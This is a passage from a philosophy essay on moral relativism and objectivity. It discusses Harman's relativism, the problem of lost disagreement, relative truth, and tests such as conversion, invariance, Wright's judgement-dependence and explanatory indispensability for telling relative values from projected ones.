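We also have to know which demands belong to the framework and why they have authority. Harman held that the reasons behind moral "oughts" come from implicit agreements. When some parties are far more powerful than others, it may be prudent for the weak to accept an agreement that treats them badly. A dissident could object that the agreement explains why people obey, but not why she should. Replying that people ought to keep their agreements would not help unless they had already agreed to that too.

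Most people also belong to several groups. Someone's religion may condemn abortion while the customs of her country allow it. Harman mentions Sophocles' Antigone, who buries her brother out of religious duty although the king has forbidden it. If she accepts two moralities, he says, it can be true both that she acted rightly relative to one and that she acted wrongly relative to the other.

Burying the body can be right relative to one morality and wrong relative to another without contradiction, but this doesn't settle what Antigone should do. A muon reaches the ground in every reference frame, but her two moralities have no such result in common, because one requires her to bury the body and the other requires her to leave it where it is.

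### Jack and Jill on eating meat

In Harman's example, Jack's moral framework forbids eating meat and Jill's allows it, so Jack says that eating meat is wrong and Jill says that it isn't. Harman holds that both judgements are true. But Stich had pointed out that, on some theories, calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it. On such a theory, Harman seems to be saying that eating meat is both wrong and not wrong.

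He answers that this principle about truth does not apply to sentences that contain an unstated relation. When Jack says "I am sick", he speaks truly if Jack is sick, not if Harman is. If Jill, watching from Saturn, says that Harman is moving, she is right, although Harman, sitting at home, can truly say that he is not.

This removes the contradiction, but it also seems to remove the disagreement, as it did for Ana and Ben over the asparagus. If Jack means only that eating meat is wrong relative to his framework, and Jill only that it isn't wrong relative to hers, each could accept what the other says. But they think they disagree. Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement, and the American philosopher Charles Stevenson had already raised it against earlier relativists.

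Harman's partial solution is that relativists who call something wrong without mentioning a framework presuppose that they share one with their listeners. If Jack and Jill both accept a demand not to cause needless suffering, they can really disagree about whether eating meat violates it, and Jack might win the argument by taking Jill to see a slaughterhouse. A relativist can also argue with an absolutist by using the framework the absolutist accepts. But if Jack and Jill discover that their basic demands differ, Harman says, they have been talking past each other, and they misuse moral language if they carry on as before.

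That may be right more often than we expect, since people who seem to disagree about principles often disagree only about facts. But it doesn't account for the cases that relativism is supposed to explain. Relativists usually begin with deep moral disagreements that no evidence or argument could resolve, and on Harman's account the two sides in these cases have nothing left to disagree about.

### Three ways to repair the disagreement

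Relativists have looked for better ways to explain the dispute between Jack and Jill when they share no framework that would settle it.

| Repair | Do they accept incompatible claims? | What remains between them |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of attitude | No | Jack opposes eating meat and Jill doesn't |
| Relative truth | Yes | Each claim is true from one standpoint and false from the other |
| No disagreement | No | They have different ways of life, and nobody can adopt both |

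Stevenson proposed that people can disagree in attitude even when they don't disagree in belief. Jack wants people to stop eating meat and Jill doesn't, so they can't both get their way. Marques explained disagreements about beauty similarly, and moral arguments are plausibly, in part, attempts to change what people want. But Jack also thinks that Jill has made a mistake, whereas two collectors who bid for the same vase have conflicting wishes without either thinking that the other is mistaken.

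This repair may also make the relational claim unnecessary. If conflicting attitudes explain why Jack and Jill argue, an expressivist will ask why we should think they are also reporting facts about frameworks. *Relativism and Expressivism* says that philosophers often use the problem of lost disagreement to argue for either expressivism or relative truth. A relativist can answer that an attitude alone doesn't explain how Jack could be mistaken about what his own principles imply.

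The second repair is John MacFarlane's idea that a claim can be true as assessed by one person and false as assessed by another. Jill then rejects the same claim that Jack accepts, and neither standpoint is privileged.

Boghossian presents a dilemma for this view, starting from Mark Richard's argument about cheese. Suppose Richard thinks that Beaufort is better than Tome and you think that it isn't. From his perspective, it is true that Beaufort is better, so your belief is false and you are mistaken. The same reasoning leads Jack to say that Jill is mistaken. But she has reasoned correctly from her own standards, so he must think that the mistake is in those standards. This commits him to saying that his standards are better than hers, and it is then hard to see why he should not call his view true without qualification.

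To avoid this, a relativist could say that a belief is correct as long as it is true from the believer's own perspective. Jill then makes no mistake, but Jack must regard her belief as just as correct as his own. Boghossian compares Jack and Jill to a person who says in the morning that it is morning and another who says in the afternoon that it is afternoon, and concludes that the disagreement has again disappeared.

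The comparison is not quite fair to MacFarlane, because the person who speaks in the morning can accept everything the other says, whereas Jack can't accept Jill's claim without giving up his own. So relative truth preserves an incompatibility that Harman's account loses. But it doesn't obviously preserve a reason to go on arguing. If Jack believes that Jill's view is as correct as his, he may still want her to change her mind, but he can't say that she would be correcting an error, so he is relying on a conflict of attitude after all.

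The third repair is to deny that relativism needs disagreement. Carol Rovane argues that people with different moralities may live in separate moral worlds. The truths of one neither support nor contradict the truths of the other, but nobody could live by both. David Velleman reaches a similar conclusion from the records of historians and anthropologists. He thinks communities divide conduct into different kinds of action, so members of two communities may have no act in common to disagree about. For example, a killing might be a sacrifice in one community, while the other has no equivalent action, even if some of its killings look the same.

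This may be true of communities that have had little contact. It doesn't fit Jack and Jill, who speak the same language, shop in the same supermarket and mean the same thing by "eating meat". Rovane also accepts that people might be unable to teach or learn from those in a different moral world. But people sometimes come to think that another society's values are better than their own in some respect. If Jill became a vegetarian after years of talking to Jack, she would probably say that he had been right all along, not that she had moved to another world.

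## How could one tell a relative value from a projected one?

A relational theorist and a projectivist can agree about what is in the asparagus and how Ana and Ben each respond to it. They disagree about whether Ana and Ben have anything to be right or wrong about, apart from their own reactions.

Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, describes anti-realism about ethics as a desire to compare ethics unfavourably with subjects such as mathematics and physical science. A fair comparison needs a test that a property such as length passes and a mere projection fails. Philosophers have proposed several such tests, but none is sufficient on its own.

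### Converting one view into another

Alan Thomas developed his test to solve a puzzle about Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere condemns an innocent sailor to death. The philosopher Peter Winch wrote that he could not have acted as Vere did, but that Vere had in a sense acted rightly for someone in his position. Winch didn't mean that Vere was right just because Vere thought so. Thomas wanted to explain how two people could agree about all the values in a situation and still reach opposite conclusions about what to do, without either being mistaken.

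He begins by separating the observer-relative from the perspectival. A measured length depends on a frame of reference but on nothing peculiar to human beings, so it is only observer-relative. A judgement is perspectival if it uses concepts that only creatures of a certain kind can grasp, as colour concepts require eyesight like ours. (Thomas adds that observer-relativity merely limits our access to the physical facts. That is true of the moon's looking small from Earth, but not of the rod, which has no frame-free length for Ana and Ben to have limited access to.)

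Some perspectival judgements seem objective and others don't. Thomas accepts that the world really is coloured, but he doubts that there are objective facts about qualia, or what it is like to have an experience, such as how yellow looks to Ana. To tell the two cases apart, he asks whether we can systematically transform judgements made from one point of view into judgements made from another. If we can, he calls the judgements perspectivally invariant, and "the perspective is, as it were, all in the epistemology", meaning that it affects only how we find out about the facts. If we can't, he calls them perspective dependent, and the perspective is part of what they are about.

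Thomas says colour passes because colour judgements are stable across a whole class of judges. But agreement is different from conversion. The rod's length differs from frame to frame and yet converts perfectly. Colour judgements are not quite stable, since people with healthy eyes disagree about which light is pure green, but we can convert those too. Let g(s) be the wavelength that looks pure green to s. For light of a nearby wavelength w:

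the light looks yellowish to s if w > g(s), and bluish to s if w < g(s)

Even a colour-blind person who knows g for Ana and for Ben can work out how such a light looks to each of them.

Thomas draws on Adrian Moore (not G. E. Moore, who attacked "my own good"). Adrian Moore holds that some judgements made from a point of view have an external counterpart, which keeps the content and leaves out the point of view. If Ana faces north across the table, the external counterpart of "The salt is to the right of the pepper" is "The salt is east of the pepper", which Ben can also say from the chair opposite. This matters, according to Jerry Fodor's *Cat's Whiskers* in the London Review of Books, because representing things from an outlook threatens objectivity only if nobody could combine two such representations from a point of view that takes in both.

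In *The Metaphysics of Perspective*, Moore compares colour with tense. "It is humid", said on 25 June, and "It is snowing", said on 25 December, can both be true, but we can't report what makes them true by saying "It is humid and it is snowing". We first have to replace the tenses with dates. Moore thinks we also can't simply add "Lemons are yellow" to a true report from a creature whose senses are incompatible with ours. But he believes any fact can be conveyed from no point of view. Describing the world in this way would not make it false that lemons are yellow, just as a history of the world without tenses would not make it false that we live in the third millennium.

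However, Moore means something quite weak by "conveying" a fact. In his sense, a complete dated history conveys what is happening now, even though a reader who had lost track of the date could not learn this from it. Likewise, a complete physical description of Ana and the dish might convey that the dish is delicious to her, even if nobody could learn from the description what she enjoys about it.

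### Thomas's amendment of Sen

Thomas used his test to revise Sen's account of Othello. He thinks Desdemona's death is equally bad from every position, including Othello's, so judgements of its value pass the test. But a person's reasons vary with whether he would be the one to do the killing. Ben can imagine facing Vere's decision, but he can't occupy Vere's position and have Vere's reason. Vere has that reason because he is the agent, not because of his personality, so he is not excusing himself by telling us what sort of man he is.

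Thomas objects that Sen counts the same evil twice, once as the badness of the death and again as its extra badness from the killer's position. This objection seems weak, because Sen does not have to add up the badness from different positions, just as we do not add a rod's length of 10 m in one frame to its length of 8 m in another.

It is also doubtful that reasons fail the test. Anyone who knows that fathers have a special reason to help their sons can work out what reason Ana's neighbour has. Working this out doesn't give them his reason, just as Ben doesn't move the salt to his own right by working out that it is on Ana's. Sen's relative values also convert perfectly under the rule that a killing counts 3 from the killer's position and 1 from anyone else's. The test therefore doesn't show that Thomas is right to keep values fixed and let only reasons vary.

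### Objectivity as invariance

Thomas mentions that the philosopher W. V. Quine advised Sen to look at the work of Felix Klein, a mathematician who classified geometries by what stays the same under a set of transformations. When we slide or turn a triangle, its lengths and angles stay the same. If we also allow enlargement, the angles stay the same but the lengths can change.

The philosopher Robert Nozick based a theory of objectivity on this idea in his book *Invariances*. McGinn, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, quotes Nozick's three marks of an objective fact. People can access it from different angles, they can agree about it, and it holds independently of their beliefs, desires, hopes and measurements. Nozick thought invariance under transformations explains all three. For example, water freezes at 0 degrees on the Celsius scale and 32 on the Fahrenheit scale,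 so neither number is an objective fact about water.

McGinn agrees about temperature scales but rejects Nozick's theory. Lengths and times vary with the frame of reference, but they are no more private or mental than the spacetime interval, which doesn't vary, so they are just as objective by Nozick's own three marks. Transformations that give the wrong answer are also too easy to find. Moving a bottle changes its position but not its shape, while denting it can change its shape but not its position. McGinn's thoughts may stay the same while his body changes position as he walks about the room, but this doesn't make his mind objective and his body subjective.

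We can avoid the objection about length by applying invariance only to complete claims. "The rod is 8 m long in Ben's frame" is true whichever frame one is in. A relative value would then be objective if, once we specify what it is relative to, the truth of claims about it does not depend on who assesses them. But Hobbes's goods would satisfy this condition, because "Ana desires the asparagus" is also true no matter who assesses it.

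Nozick extended the idea to ethics, where he appealed to the Golden Rule. The Mises Review objects that a close-knit group able to prey on others might also have prospered in evolution, and asks why rules that require aggression against strangers don't belong to an objective ethics too. It suggests that Nozick might reply that such rules don't generalise, but "Everyone should help their own group against strangers" generalises easily and stays the same when people change places.

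### A conversion rule for attitudes

A projectivist can also write conversion rules. Suppose an act is wrong for a person if and only if that person disapproves of doing it. Dunaway points out in *Realism and Objectivity* that most philosophers would readily say that morality is then not objective. Yet the rule is clear, and anyone who knows what Ana and Ben disapprove of can use it to work out what is wrong for each of them.

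Astrology shows that two sets of claims can convert exactly into each other and both be wrong. Most Western astrologers measure the zodiac from the spring equinox, while most Indian astrologers measure it from the stars, and the two systems now differ by about 24 degrees. If the Sun was at 10 degrees of Leo in the Western system when Ana was born, it was at 16 degrees of Cancer in the Indian one. With a handbook for each system, we could convert everything one astrologer says about Ana's character into what the other would say, even though neither astrologer knows anything about her character.

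The fact that others can discover a person's attitudes doesn't make values that depend on those attitudes objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a universe of the kind George Berkeley believed in, where tables are only ideas in minds. An angel could look into Fred's mind and discover that he is seeing a table, and this fact wouldn't depend on the angel's own mind. But the table would still not be objective in any robust sense. Similarly, an anthropologist who records that Ben disapproves of something has discovered a fact about Ben without discovering that the thing is wrong.

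We can convert a rod's length between frames using their relative speed, and estimate a dog's reaction to chocolate from its weight and metabolism, without needing anyone's opinion about the rod or the chocolate. But to work out whether an act is wrong for Ben under the rule about disapproval, we need to know whether he disapproves of that very act. So we should also require that we can work out a relative value from something other than the subject's response to the thing in question.

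Even this is not quite enough, because we can sometimes predict responses. A genetic test can often show that PTC will taste bitter to Ana before she tries it. So we should also ask what would happen if only the response changed. If a hypnotist cured Ben of his disgust, asparagus would no longer be disgusting to him, but it would still set off his allergy. If a change in Ana's brain made PTC taste sweet to her, it would be sweet to her, whatever her genes.

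The bitterness therefore depends on a response, but it doesn't follow that Ana projects it. "Bitter to Ana" means only that the powder affects her in a certain way, and it does. We should suspect projection when someone claims more than the response and its causes support, for instance that everyone ought to find the powder revolting. The other tests help us judge whether anything else supports the claim.

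### Do the best judges discover it or settle it?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates thinks that the gods love these acts because they are pious, whereas Euthyphro thinks that they are pious because the gods love them. Crispin Wright calls this a disagreement about the order of determination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out his method for settling such disagreements, which starts from a formula:

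If conditions C hold, then x is F if and only if S judges that x is F.

For colour, C would include good light, normal eyesight and attention. Wright puts the conditions first because of cases like a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in the dark. If someone switches on the light to look at it, it turns green. That doesn't show it was green in the dark, so the formula applies only once the light is on.

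Wright holds that the best judgements settle whether x is F, and don't merely discover it, if the formula meets four requirements:

- Anyone who has the concept can know that the formula is true without doing experiments.
- We can describe the conditions informatively, and not just as whatever it takes to get the right answer.
- The conditions don't presuppose which things are F.
- The best explanation of why the formula meets the other requirements is that the best judgements settle what is F.

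Wright thinks colour meets all four requirements, so he calls it "judgement-dependent". He means only that judgements made in good conditions settle what colour a thing is. Someone can still be wrong about the colour of a jacket they see under yellow lamps.

Shape does not meet the requirements. To tell by eye whether something is pear-shaped, we have to look at it from several sides, which works only if it already has a shape and keeps it while we look. A team of observers could avoid this problem by looking from all sides at once. But measurements overrule eyesight about shape, and we know only from experience that the two usually agree. Pain meets the first three requirements but not the last. We are hardly ever wrong about whether we are in pain, but that is because we feel it, not because our judgement settles the matter.

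Wright's moral example is the judgement that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. A good judge of the remark would have to know the facts, reason well, pay attention and be morally suitable, for instance by accepting the right principles. But who is morally suitable is itself a moral question, so the conditions for being a good judge assume part of what the judge's verdict should settle. Wright concludes that the comparison with colour "can only encourage a misconceived confidence in the objectivity of morals".

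He doesn't conclude that wrongness is like shape. Shapes interact with other qualities in many ways, and evolution can help explain why our eyes are good at detecting them. He sees no sign of a similar explanation of how we could detect moral value. A quality can fail the requirements because the facts about it don't depend on our judgement or because there are no such facts, and failing the requirements doesn't show which. Being a witch would fail too, since a suitable judge would already have to know how to recognise witches.

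### Does the value explain anything?

Harman thought we could test for moral facts by asking whether we need them to explain what we observe. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, she judges that a proton has passed through. The best explanation of her judgement includes the proton. But when Jane sees some youths hurting a cat, her upbringing and her view of the cat seem enough to explain why she judges the act wrong.

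Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, states the principle behind this test: only properties that figure in the best explanation of experience are real. Many realists accept the principle and argue that moral properties satisfy it, but Leiter objects that nobody has shown that they do.

Nicholas Sturgeon, a moral realist, replied to Harman by asking whether Jane would still have judged the act wrong if it had not been wrong. Peped's *Summary* of his argument distinguishes two readings of this question. On the first, Jane's general moral beliefs are roughly correct. The act would then have to differ in some ordinary way to not be wrong, for instance by not hurting the cat, and Jane would not have condemned it. On the second, her moral beliefs are wildly mistaken, and an act just like this one is not wrong. She would still have condemned it. Similarly, if the physicist's theories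 were wildly mistaken, and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still have believed that she had observed a proton. Sturgeon concludes that Harman has not found a special problem for ethics.

This shows that we can't test a single fact without assuming a theory, but assuming one makes the test too easy to pass. A witch-hunter could also say that if the woman had not been a witch, she would not have had the marks of one, and he would not have accused her. So we have to ask which theory explains more. Relational facts often explain a lot. The fact that chocolate is poisonous to dogs explains the terrier's seizure, and the match between Tad's wants and his interests explains why he recovered faster than Lonnie.

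Subjectivists can use the same method. Brandhorst (2007), in *The Foundations of Practical Reason*, argues that moral judgements can be true without being objective, and takes colour as his model. His main reason is that human nature and the social practice of using moral words explain our moral judgements. Everyone has to accept that both exist, while a realist must add a moral reality independent of them.

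Barry Stroud, whose work Moore discusses, calls an explanation of a belief "unmasking" if it does not have to suppose that the belief is true. An explanation can include the fact that makes a belief true without using the belief's own terms. A doctor could explain why Ben believes asparagus is bad for him by describing his antibodies and his swollen throat, without using the word "bad". This would not unmask his belief, because the swelling is part of what makes asparagus bad for him. We therefore have to know what a value would consist in before we can conclude that attitudes explain everything. If a value is supposed to be a demand on everyone, whatever they want, nothing in the ordinary explanation of Jane's judgement looks like such a demand.

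### Three gaps

Oddie proposes another way to distinguish realism from its rivals. A realist separates how things appear, what people believe and how things are, which leaves a gap between each pair. A stick in water can look bent when it is straight, which is an illusion. Ana can believe that a rod is longer than it is, which is an error. And someone can believe that the stick is straight while it still looks bent, which is a conflict between appearance and belief. According to Oddie, anti-realists try to close one or more of these gaps.

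Protagoras held that a wind is as cold as it seems to each person, which leaves no gap between appearance and reality. For taste, there is a small gap. Miracle berries contain a protein that makes lemons taste sweet for a while, but we would not say that the lemons have become sweet. Ben's mistaken belief that he likes oysters shows that people can also be wrong about their own tastes. All three gaps can therefore exist for something that depends entirely on a person's mind, so finding them does not establish mind-independence.

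Quasi-realists can also accept gaps between how things seem and how they are. Blackburn can say that cruelty might seem fine to him and still be wrong, and treat this as a moral commitment. Asking how an illusion comes about is more informative. Chappell notes that it is not very puzzling how a rose could be red without seeming red to the person looking at it, because odd lighting can cause this. We have some idea of what plays the role of odd lighting when people judge character, such as flattery or envy, but much less idea of what could play that role when a whole community misjudges cruelty.

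### Is objectivity itself normative?

The tests so far assume that we can tell what belongs to the subject from what belongs to the world. Dasgupta argues that this distinction rests on a fact about how we *ought* to think. He infers this from his requirement that a fully objective judgement use concepts that are right independently of us.

Suppose some geologists use "grue" for anything that is green if someone first observes it before 2050, and blue if not. They use "gremerald" for anything that is an emerald if someone first observes it before 2050, and a sapphire if not. All gremeralds are grue, and the geologists would not make false predictions, since a gremerald that someone first sees in 2060 will be a blue sapphire. But they seem to be using the wrong concepts.

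David Lewis and Ted Sider would say that some properties are natural and others are not. Dasgupta argues that even if green is natural and grue isn't, this alone doesn't make it right to think in terms of green. He imagines a community, the Gruesters, who say that grue is "gratural" and that it is "gright" to think in terms of gratural properties. Our position and theirs are symmetrical unless there is a further fact that our way of thinking is really the right one. If we explain that fact by some other property, the Gruesters can do the same with a rival property. Dasgupta concludes that we eventually need a normative fact that doesn't reduce to anything else.

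The line between thinker and world raises the same problem. When Ana sees a square, we treat its having four equal sides and angles as a fact about the figure. But Ana also has the odd property of being such that the figure has four equal sides and angles. If someone counted that property as part of her point of view, squareness would depend on her point of view. Dasgupta admits that this would strike us as insane, but he thinks it could be a mistake only if there is a fact about the right way to draw the line.

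If Dasgupta is correct, Mackie could not argue that physics is objective and value is not because there are no irreducible normative facts, since the objectivity of physics would itself require such a fact. But the argument doesn't establish that anything has value. Dasgupta rejects irreducible normative facts, so he concludes that nothing is objective in this demanding sense. He still allows a thinner sense, in which a judgement can reflect the world and not us, given where we happen to draw the line. We can use this sense to distinguish theobromine's effect on a terrier from Ben's feelings about asparagus.

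### Seven cases

*Grounding objectivity* lists several meanings of "objective", including existing independently of minds and being independent of a subject's point of view. A property can be objective in one of these senses but not in another.

| | Can we convert it without asking how the subject responds to this thing? | Do the best judges discover it or settle it? | Does it help explain anything? | Can it seem other than it is? |
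|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | Discover | Yes | Yes |
| Toxicity | Roughly | Discover | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Yes, from responses to other things | Settle, according to Wright | Disputed | Yes |
| Flavour | Sometimes | Settle, each for themselves | A little | Yes, slightly |
| Good for someone | Yes for health, partly for careers | Discover for health, unclear for careers | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator-relative value | Yes, given a rule | Unclear | Not obviously | Yes |
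| Moral wrongness | Yes, given a framework | Neither, according to Wright | Disputed | Yes, but projectivists can agree |

The entries for colour depend on what colour is. Once we know which light looks pure green to Ana, we can predict how similar lights will look to her, but we have to ask her about the first one. If redness is just a way of reflecting light, as some philosophers think, then the best judges discover it, and it helps to explain what we see.

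The flavour row is about being delicious or bitter *to someone*. Ana settles whether a dish is delicious to her, unless she has a cold or has just eaten a miracle berry. She takes a second helping because the dish is delicious to her, but this explanation isn't very deep, since "delicious to her" means little more than that she tends to enjoy it. If we ask whether a food is delicious in itself, we have nothing to convert and little to explain. This may be why, as Kirwin reports, many philosophers find the idea of inherent value in ice cream almost ridiculous.

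Some things that are good for a person seem to be relative values rather than projected ones, but other cases are harder to classify. Clear fluids would help a dehydrated traveller whatever he felt about them, and a doctor can discover this from a blood test. It is less clear what a career counsellor discovers. If Ana came to love music, a musical career might become good for her *because* she loved it, and her response would then partly determine what is good for her. But she could still be wrong beforehand about whether the career would suit her, and whether it does suit her helps to explain how her life goes.

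Evaluator-relative value converts between positions as neatly as length does between frames, but we can't check the conversion rule by measurement. Suppose someone used 2 instead of 1.25 for γ when converting Ana's measurements of the two flashes into Ben's. The distance between the flashes would come out as 20 m, and light would travel 12 m in the time between them. The squared interval would then be 144 − 400 = −256 instead of −100, and the results wouldn't match Ben's own measurements. If someone said that a killing counts 10 rather than 3 from the killer's position, no measurement would come out wrong. Describing the positions in more detail doesn't help, because with enough detail we can make any judgement correct from some position. Othello's horror doesn't help either, because his belief that he killed an innocent woman is enough to explain it. This doesn't show that evaluator-relative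 value is a projection, but we could only work out which rule to use by moral argument.

Wrongness relative to a framework also converts, since anyone who knows a community's basic demands can work out what they forbid. But if people's dispositions to accept those demands changed enough, an act could stop being wrong relative to their framework. Harman can rightly reply that this is still a real relation. His critics think he has answered a different question from theirs, which was whether cruelty is wrong for people who accept no demand against it.

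Agreement among people who reason well might answer that question, though conversion can't. Moore points out in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* that something could force moral reasoning towards particular conclusions even if those conclusions did not describe an independent reality. Kant held a view of this kind. If Smith's hope came true and good reasoning led every rational creature to condemn cruelty, the condemnation would be more than a projection of human feelings, even if the reasoning had not discovered a pre-existing fact.
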